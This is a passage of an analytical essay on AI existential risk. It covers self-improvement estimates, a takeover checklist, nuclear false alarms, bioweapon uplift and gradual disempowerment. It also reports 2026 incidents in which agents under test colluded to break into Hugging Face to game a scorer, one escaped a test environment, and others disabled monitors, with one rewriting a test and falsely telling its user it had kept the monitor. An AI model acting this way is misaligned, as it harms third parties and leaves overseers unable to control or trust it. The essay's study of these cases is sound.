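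Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition and put in rough figures, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

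That verdict is fragile. The same paper lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and we can put them into its formula:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. The 9% is also uncertain, because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Surveys give speedups of 1.4 to 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues find hard to interpret. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Models have also advanced, and by November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of AI models, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS.

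Even if an acceleration starts, it might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to zero, training will be only twice as efficient, and progress will stall until AI can improve the other process. Shortages of data, of chips for experiments or of human judgment about what to try could have the same effect. Higher revenue could ease some of these shortages by paying for more chips.

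Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the common observation that AI agents working alone have so far found only the easy improvements. Harder improvements take a lot of work, as in the public contest to train a small model quickly, which METR used to test agents. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An agent that quickly tries the obvious ideas saves them little of that time.

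AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it could happen while the wider economy hardly changed. This possibility bears directly on the dispute between Bundy and Abramson, because self-improvement would then lead to the all-round superiority that Good imagined only if the gains spread to tasks that are harder to check.

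### From limits to safety

Some researchers, by contrast, conclude from what AI can't do that it is safe. A much-publicized example is work that researchers from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt presented at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They studied "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear in LLMs as they get larger, though nobody trained for them. If models can acquire planning or reasoning without warning, they might acquire dangerous abilities the same way.

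In more than 1,000 experiments, the researchers tested models with and without worked examples or training to follow instructions. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), combined with memory and a command of language. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, gives the example of questions about social situations. Earlier researchers thought that models had learned about social life, but he says the models had become better at following instructions. He infers that LLMs don't reason independently, need clear instructions for anything complex, and so pose no existential threat.

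The study is evidence against one route to danger, in which a model suddenly gains abilities that nobody asked for, but the larger conclusion doesn't follow from it. A system that does only what it is told can still do terrible things if the instructions are harmful or badly thought out, and one AI can write detailed instructions for another. The study also explained how models get their results, but not how capable that mechanism could make them. Picking up a new task from a few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so a model that did it extremely well would hardly be harmless. The experiments also predate reasoning models and the agents of 2026.

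Tayyar Madabushi infers from the limits of current AI that it is safe, which is the inference Abramson accused Bundy of making. But Tayyar Madabushi accepts that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential risk.

Baum also doubted that deep learning would lead to a takeover, but he set out what would change his mind. His takeover catastrophe has two parts: AI systems gain control of the world, and they use it in a way that causes catastrophe. The risk is the chance that AI is able to take over, multiplied by the chance that it would then do so with catastrophic results. He drew six relevant capabilities from earlier work, mainly Bostrom's, added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, and compared the list with the LLMs of the time:

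| Characteristic | LLMs in Baum's 2024 assessment |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Only within particular domains, such as coding exercises |
| Strategy | Poor, even on basic planning tasks |
| Manipulating people | Some ability; GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker would solve a test meant to block robots |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but not able to run operations alone |
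| Research on new technology | A tool for human scientists |
| Economic productivity | Promising but limited |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear |

Baum thought strategy was probably the most important of these, and it was among the weakest. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, it gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". He thought the chance that such models could take over was low, perhaps very low. For future models, he put the risk above zero but would not say by how much, because experts disagreed about deep learning and had already been surprised by LLMs. He added that the seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

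Baum recommends watching the capabilities on his list as warning signs and acting more aggressively if they increase, which makes his assessment more useful than a flat statement that LLMs are safe. Several of those capabilities have since increased. He wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if LLMs did most of the leading research on LLMs. Claude's 26% at Anthropic is below that level but far above anything he could cite in 2024. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI restricted the model to approved customers. The long tasks that agents now complete also require more planning than writing a reversible sentence does.

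None of this shows that a current system could defeat organized human opposition, which is far harder than finishing a long programming job. But Baum's reassurance was about the models of 2024, and applying it to those of late 2026 would require going through his list again. His method also covers a catastrophe in which people gradually hand over the economy to many AI systems until they can't take it back, without any single machine seizing power.

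## How AI short of general intelligence could threaten humanity indirectly

Abramson wrote that smart machines threaten humanity "in indirect ways" but hardly explained how. Other writers have proposed several ways AI could contribute to a disaster, through weapons, criminals, institutions or the economy. None of them requires a machine to seek power or outwit the human race. Each requires a series of events, and the whole series can't be more probable than its least probable step. Often the doubtful step is the last one, from a terrible disaster to one from which humanity never recovers.

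### Weapons and false alarms

Bundy made an exception for machines that can start a nuclear war. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached orbit. Satellites would detect a launch and x-ray lasers would fire within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false detection would probably start the war the system was supposed to prevent. The physicist Edward Teller's lasers would have been powered by nuclear explosions, so firing them by mistake would have set off nuclear weapons in space, which Soviet commanders could have taken for an attack. Bundy and colleagues from Edinburgh presented their analysis to British defence scientists involved in the project, who admitted that they agreed. The Americans later replaced the plan with a more modest one.

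Simpler warning systems had already given false alarms. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes how a radar in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet attack on 5 October 1960, with a certainty of 99.9%. The radar had picked up "echoes from the moon", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Bundy mentions that a flock of geese set off another alarm. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a missile from a submarine, and officers convened an emergency conference. The following month, American and Canadian air defence reported a Soviet missile attack, and an official woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the alarm turned out to be false. The apparent cause was a routine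 test of an overworked computer system.

These systems had little to do with modern AI, but AI could fail in the same way. A figure like 99.9% can only reflect the possibilities that a system's designers considered, and the radar's designers had evidently not considered the moon. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were wrong for a similar reason. The officers who received the 1960 alarm also had information that the radar lacked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack on the United States very unlikely.

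Some invented numbers show how much depends on the human check. Suppose a warning system assesses 1,000 suspicious events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. Over 30 years it will assess 30,000 events and give three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that a person checks every alarm and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. The chance that at least one gets past both the machine and the person falls to about 3%. It rises quickly if the person is less careful:

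| Share of false alarms that the person confirms | Chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% |
| 1 in 2 | 78% |
| All of them | 95% |

The 3% figure is based on the assumption that the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. An operator isn't an independent check if their only information comes from the same screen, or if they have learned that the machine is nearly always right. Experiments on how people judge AI suggest that many operators would trust the machine too much.

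A more accurate machine could therefore increase the risk. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000, but operators come to trust the machine so much that they confirm half of its false alarms, the 30-year risk is 14%. It was 3% with the less accurate machine and a careful operator.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers defer to machines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software. The crews had very little time to decide. Cold War satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, long enough to compare one sensor with another, but the Strategic Defense Initiative would have allowed only seconds.

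Governments say they will keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed that people should make the decision itself. In late 2025 a large majority of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though several nuclear powers voted against it.

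No nuclear power has publicly given an AI the authority to order a launch. But American commanders have said they want AI to help them process warning data and weigh their options, and outsiders can't check how much of this work it already does. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI's summary may have only formal control over the decision to launch.

Bundy also cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a sign of how fast automated systems can fail together. According to a report by American financial regulators that September, an investment firm had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate of 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and so made the first program sell faster. The main American share index fell as much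 as about 9% that day. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

Each trading program in the flash crash was following its instructions, so testing them one by one might not have revealed the danger. The crash also shows that automatic safeguards can work, since a simple automatic pause in trading stopped the fall sooner than a person could have. But the market had an exchange that could pause everyone's trading and cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. Two hostile nuclear powers have no shared authority that could pause both sides, and neither can undo a missile strike.

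This is the easiest indirect route to believe, because it needs no advance in AI and its early steps have already happened several times. Each time, people stopped the chain before a launch. Even if they failed to, the war would also have to end civilization for good, perhaps through a "nuclear winter" in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Parfit assumes in his comparison of the two wars that survivors could recover, but that is an open question.

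### Help for attackers

AI could also help a small group to kill far more people than it otherwise could. Governments worry especially about biological weapons. With AI's help, someone with little training might learn to produce and release a dangerous virus, which might spread faster than health services could respond. To threaten humanity, though, the disease would have to do far more lasting damage than the Black Death did.

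Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with the laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

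The LLMs probably helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group got that far. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

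The trial also happens to test Bundy's claim that people overrate AI. Between weeks two and eight, participants without LLMs became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs had helped.

A result of 5.2% against 6.6% is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial used models from mid-2025, and specialized biology tools that make fewer errors have since appeared. It also did not include trained biologists, who can tell when an LLM's answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did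 not have to obtain their own materials, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out.

Even modest help from AI could matter if many groups tried to cause a pandemic. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to 13%, and if it makes them 2.6 times as likely, to 23%. These figures are only illustrative, because the trial measured single laboratory tasks, not attacks. AI might also matter more by persuading people to try than by helping those who would have tried anyway, an effect that no laboratory trial can measure.

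Similar reasoning applies to attacks on computers, except that an AI agent can do much of the work itself, as the incidents of 2026 showed. These attacks require no manual skill, so a lack of it does not stop attackers. But a power grid failure does not spread from person to person as a pandemic does, and engineers can usually repair the grid.

### Making other dangers worse

In both of these cases, AI makes an existing danger worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) generalize this idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, using Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that might not end humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

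They identify several ways AI could be a risk factor without being general. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers and divert money and attention from other dangers. Recommendation systems that spread false information could make the public less willing to cooperate in a pandemic or to act on climate change. Automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. They also cite Ord's observation that the international convention against biological weapons has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than it takes to run the average McDonald's restaurant. Where protection is that weak, even a small extra strain could matter a great deal.

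A risk factor adds more risk when the danger it worsens is larger. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If AI raised each risk by a fifth, it would add 0.02 percentage points to the nuclear risk and 0.7 points to the pandemic risk. On these numbers, AI's help to attackers would matter far more than its effect on nuclear tension. Someone who thinks Ord overestimated the pandemic risk would disagree, and nobody has good evidence for either of his estimates.

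Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their comparisons between risk factors speculative and deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. Methods that could help someone design a virus could also help design a vaccine, and AI that detects intrusions might offset AI that carries them out. Their paper shows that AI could increase existential risk by these routes, but not that it increases it overall.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers what could happen if many such harms built up. Under her decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

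In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and countries too divided to cooperate drift into war. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackouts, but the earlier harms have left this one too weak to do so.

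One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilizations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because it disrupted nearly every country at once without causing a general collapse, and international connections helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines.

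The accumulative hypothesis holds only if damage from AI can build up to the point of collapse despite repairs, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that damage starts at zero, AI adds 5 units each year, and institutions repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year. Damage will level off at 50 units, where repairs also equal 5 units a year. A society that collapses at 60 units will therefore stay safe indefinitely. But if the damage also weakens institutions so that they can repair only 5% a year, damage will rise towards 100 units and pass 60 after about 18 years.

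A growing list of harms from AI does not by itself show that society is heading for collapse. Supporting Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires evidence that harms are arriving faster than people can deal with them, or that they are damaging the courts, newspapers and governments that people need to repair them. She wants researchers to monitor such effects and simulate how they interact, but she does not say where the threshold lies. Without a stated threshold, it is hard to know what observation would count against her hypothesis.

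### When institutions no longer need people

Bundy's other exception was the automation of most human work, which he expected to come from a combination of narrow systems directed by people. Workers would become far more productive and services much cheaper. He left open whether everyone would still have a satisfying job and enough to live on, and thought the problem was more political and social than technical.

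That coalition could employ very few people. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work in an occupation, each person doing the remaining tenth can handle ten times as many cases, so employment will hold steady only if demand grows tenfold. That might happen with legal advice, which many people can't afford, but it is very unlikely with funerals. AI may also take over some of the coordination, as it has begun to do by reviewing other agents' drafts.

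Early employment data showed no general collapse in jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.

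The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone or cutting pay. So far the data fit Bundy's picture of people working alongside AI, but both studies predate the agents of 2026, which can do much more on their own.

Mass unemployment would endanger people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed argument that it could also endanger humanity as a whole. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want.

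The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A company that replaces people with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage over competitors that don't.
2. As more companies do this, people earn a smaller share of income, so the economy responds less to what they want.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of wages, and on AI instead of officials and soldiers. They then have less reason to listen to citizens and less to fear from protests.
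4. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which makes it harder for them to understand what is happening and organize against it.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may not even be able to secure food and land.

All of this could happen without any machine planning it. An AI that does exactly what its owner asks would still contribute to it, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

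People could lose influence without getting poorer. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at about 60% for over a century. If it fell to 30% while the economy doubled, workers as a whole would earn as much as before, but the share of spending they controlled would halve. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs because AI companies could outbid them for land and energy.

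Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would not solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on their work. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and tend to ignore their citizens.

The comparison is useful, but oil states differ. Norway has remained a democracy and saves much of its oil income for future generations, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries also have political influence, although most no longer work, because they vote and own property. The third step is therefore the weakest. People who lose their economic usefulness don't automatically lose their votes, savings and legal rights, and a country might preserve these if it settles who owns the gains from AI before its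 workers lose their bargaining power. Whether voting would be enough to protect them is untested, though, because no democracy has yet had a whole population whose labour nobody needed.

Gradual disempowerment is also a doubtful example of a danger from AI short of general intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making and companionship. A single machine that could do this would be AGI by most definitions. But their argument doesn't depend on a single machine, and Bundy's coalition of narrow systems might be enough if it covered most jobs and needed few people to run it. Gradual disempowerment would then be one way automation could become the existential threat Bundy thought it might be.

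### Whether institutions would adapt

The best-known reply to such scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than getting people to use it. Companies have to turn the method into reliable products, and customers then have to reorganize their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, since owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

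They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising and controlling AI, which is close to what Bundy predicted. They also think slow adoption will give governments time to respond. Since nobody can foresee every danger, they recommend that societies build resilience by strengthening their defences and their ability to recover, rather than rely on preventing the spread of powerful AI. In the model of damage and repair, this means raising the repair rate.

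The history of self-driving cars supports them, since it took thirteen years to get from Boss's victory to a public driverless service in one area. Software agents could spread faster because they need no new vehicles or buildings. Claude's role in Anthropic's own research grew very quickly in 2026, but an AI company is far from a typical early adopter.

Slow adoption reduces some of these dangers more than others. It does little to reduce the risk from attackers, who don't need a hospital's approval or a redesigned factory. Armed forces can be cautious buyers, but a government that thinks its rival is automating has a reason to hurry. Kulveit and colleagues didn't assume that change would be quick. If people lost influence gradually over 40 years, they would have time to resist, but they might not notice the loss until resistance had become difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves take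 inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy seriously, although they don't expect these to lead to extinction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He says their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that would slow the decline, such as people forming movements, passing laws and refusing to use technologies they dislike.

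This is largely fair to Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which protests only add to the chaos, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They expect competition to eliminate companies that hold out, and they worry that governments with AI police could stop protests before they start. The history of industrialization gives some support to both sides. Workers did win shorter hours and safer factories, but partly because they could strike, and a strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

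Jedlička argues that people's expectations of advanced AI may cause the most serious disruption, before the technology itself arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar effect in the labour market. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then have to rely on AI even for work that people could have done better.

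To tell whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much of what people read and watch is still made by people, and whether voting still changes what governments do. Labour's share of income is the easiest of these to measure, but it could fall while people kept control through shareholdings and public funds, or hold steady while managers approved decisions they no longer understood.

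## What recorded incidents show

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Abramson feared, but we can use the damage that systems have already done to test Bundy's claim that the harm comes from machines that are too dumb and falls on individual people. Most of the well-known failures before 2026 fit both parts of the claim. The 2026 incidents are harder to fit, because many involved agents that were very good at things their operators didn't want them to do.

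### Failures of competence

In March 2018 a Tesla steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The car was running on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the system's limitations had caused the steering error. It also found that the driver had relied on Autopilot too much and that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

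Another American agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, analysed 467 crashes involving Autopilot. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which is almost exactly the danger Bundy had in mind.

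The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right. A later study at the same university found that the model did little better than chance before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Nobody knows how many patients it harmed, because doctors caught many of the cases it missed.

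In the third case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for relying on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with invented material from AI, a count that excludes inventions nobody noticed.

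A more competent system would have done less harm in each case, and the victims were individual drivers, patients and clients. The sepsis model, however, failed at the one job it was built for, as Watson did with cancer. Users were applying the sepsis model to its intended task, so a warning against using it for other tasks would not have helped.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two accounts from August establish most of what happened. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had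 access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. Each was supposed to work alone, without the internet. Many had tasks they could not solve as instructed. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

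The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a method of producing the secret string for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automatic scorer to check how they got the string. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the string was obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

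The known damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California later alleged the attack had occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks.

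Luck helped limit the attack. Many of the agents, including those coordinating it, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant. California's complaint also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents searching for weaknesses, and that OpenAI assumed this was part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings.

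### Other incidents of 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found its systems hacking into places they shouldn't have been.

In September OpenAI reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it did not find that they had accessed private data. On the same day an outside laboratory, Transluce, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude attack on a Department of Education website, but the attack failed (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

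California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stopped it. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

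In two smaller cases in October, unlike in the July attack, the agents were doing ordinary office work. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' feedback into test questions and told it not to send messages, to prevent leaks. When the monitoring system interrupted the job, the agent applied this instruction to the monitor too and switched off its alerts to the security team. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the monitor itself kept running.

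Three days later another agent removed a monitor while moving code between projects, although a fellow agent had warned it to keep the monitor on. It rewrote a test to check that the monitor was absent, then told the user it had not removed the monitor. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says the agents in both incidents had considered keeping the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI caught each case the day it happened. It does not yet have a satisfying explanation, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that it is still trying to determine whether the models tend to evade monitoring.

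| Case | Main cause | Who was harmed | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Lack of competence | Drivers and others on the road | Attentive drivers |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Lack of competence | Patients, number unknown | Doctors' own judgment |
| Invented legal citations | Lack of competence | Clients and courts | Lawyers and judges who looked up the cases |
| Hugging Face | Unexpected capability; agents overrode the scope | Hugging Face and some of its customers | Runs that ended early, then a lockout |
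| Anthropic's tests | Misread scope, after an error in the set-up | Three organizations | Unclear |
| Australian websites (alleged) | Unexpected capability | Unclear | Unclear |
| Department of Education | Overstepped scope | No known victim | The attack was crude |
| 20 September escape (alleged in part) | Unexpected capability | No known victim | Staff who stopped the run |
| Monitors in October | Misread scope | No known victim | Detection the same day |

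The causes in the table are judgments, and the cases with little public detail could move to another category once more is known.

### Too dumb or too smart

One way to apply Bundy's labels is to ask what change to the system would have prevented the harm. Autopilot needed to see the road better, so it was too dumb. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done no damage if they had been worse at hacking, like whatever tried the Department of Education's website. They would also have had no reason to attack if they had understood how OpenAI scored the test. They were too capable at hacking and too ignorant of the scoring, so both labels can apply to the same system.

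Bundy could fairly say that this incident supports him, because an agent that breaks into a company for information it can't use looks very much like his machine that is brilliant in one area and dumb elsewhere. His picture of separate abilities explains the incident well, but his claim that danger comes from the dumbness explains only part of it, since an equally dumb agent without the skill would have failed harmlessly.

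Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents had recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Another reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents might not have seen their work as cheating. It drew on a report by Hugging Face's investigators, who could reconstruct what the agents had done but did not have their reasoning.

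So the July agents had the relevant information and acted against it, whereas the one that switched off the alerts seems to have misread its instructions. OpenAI's partial explanation is that, during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed their surroundings for ways to cheat more and more often, and the training rewarded them for it. If that is right, the defect was in what the agents pursued, and better information would not have removed it. This is Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation.

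These findings warrant caution because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to its actions. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They say it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

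The second half of Bundy's claim has held up better. The victims in 2026 were mostly organizations, and possibly a foreign government, so the harm now extends beyond individual people. But nobody is known to have died, and no incident came close to threatening humanity as a whole.

### Whether systems can announce their limits

Bundy's remedy was that AI systems should recognize when they are out of their depth and warn their users. ChatGPT failed this test in the *Mata* case when it vouched for a decision it had made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because developers score them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains by guessing if

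p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c ÷ (1 + c).

When the penalty *c* for a wrong answer is 0, as on most benchmarks, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. When the penalty is 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Developers can make models guess less often. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost as many right answers (22% against 24%). But models that get more answers right don't necessarily guess less. Late in 2025, the company Artificial Analysis tested dozens of models on 6,000 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the most right, 53%, but when it failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

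Questions with short answers are a fairly easy case. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, where users most need a warning of failure, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may do better.

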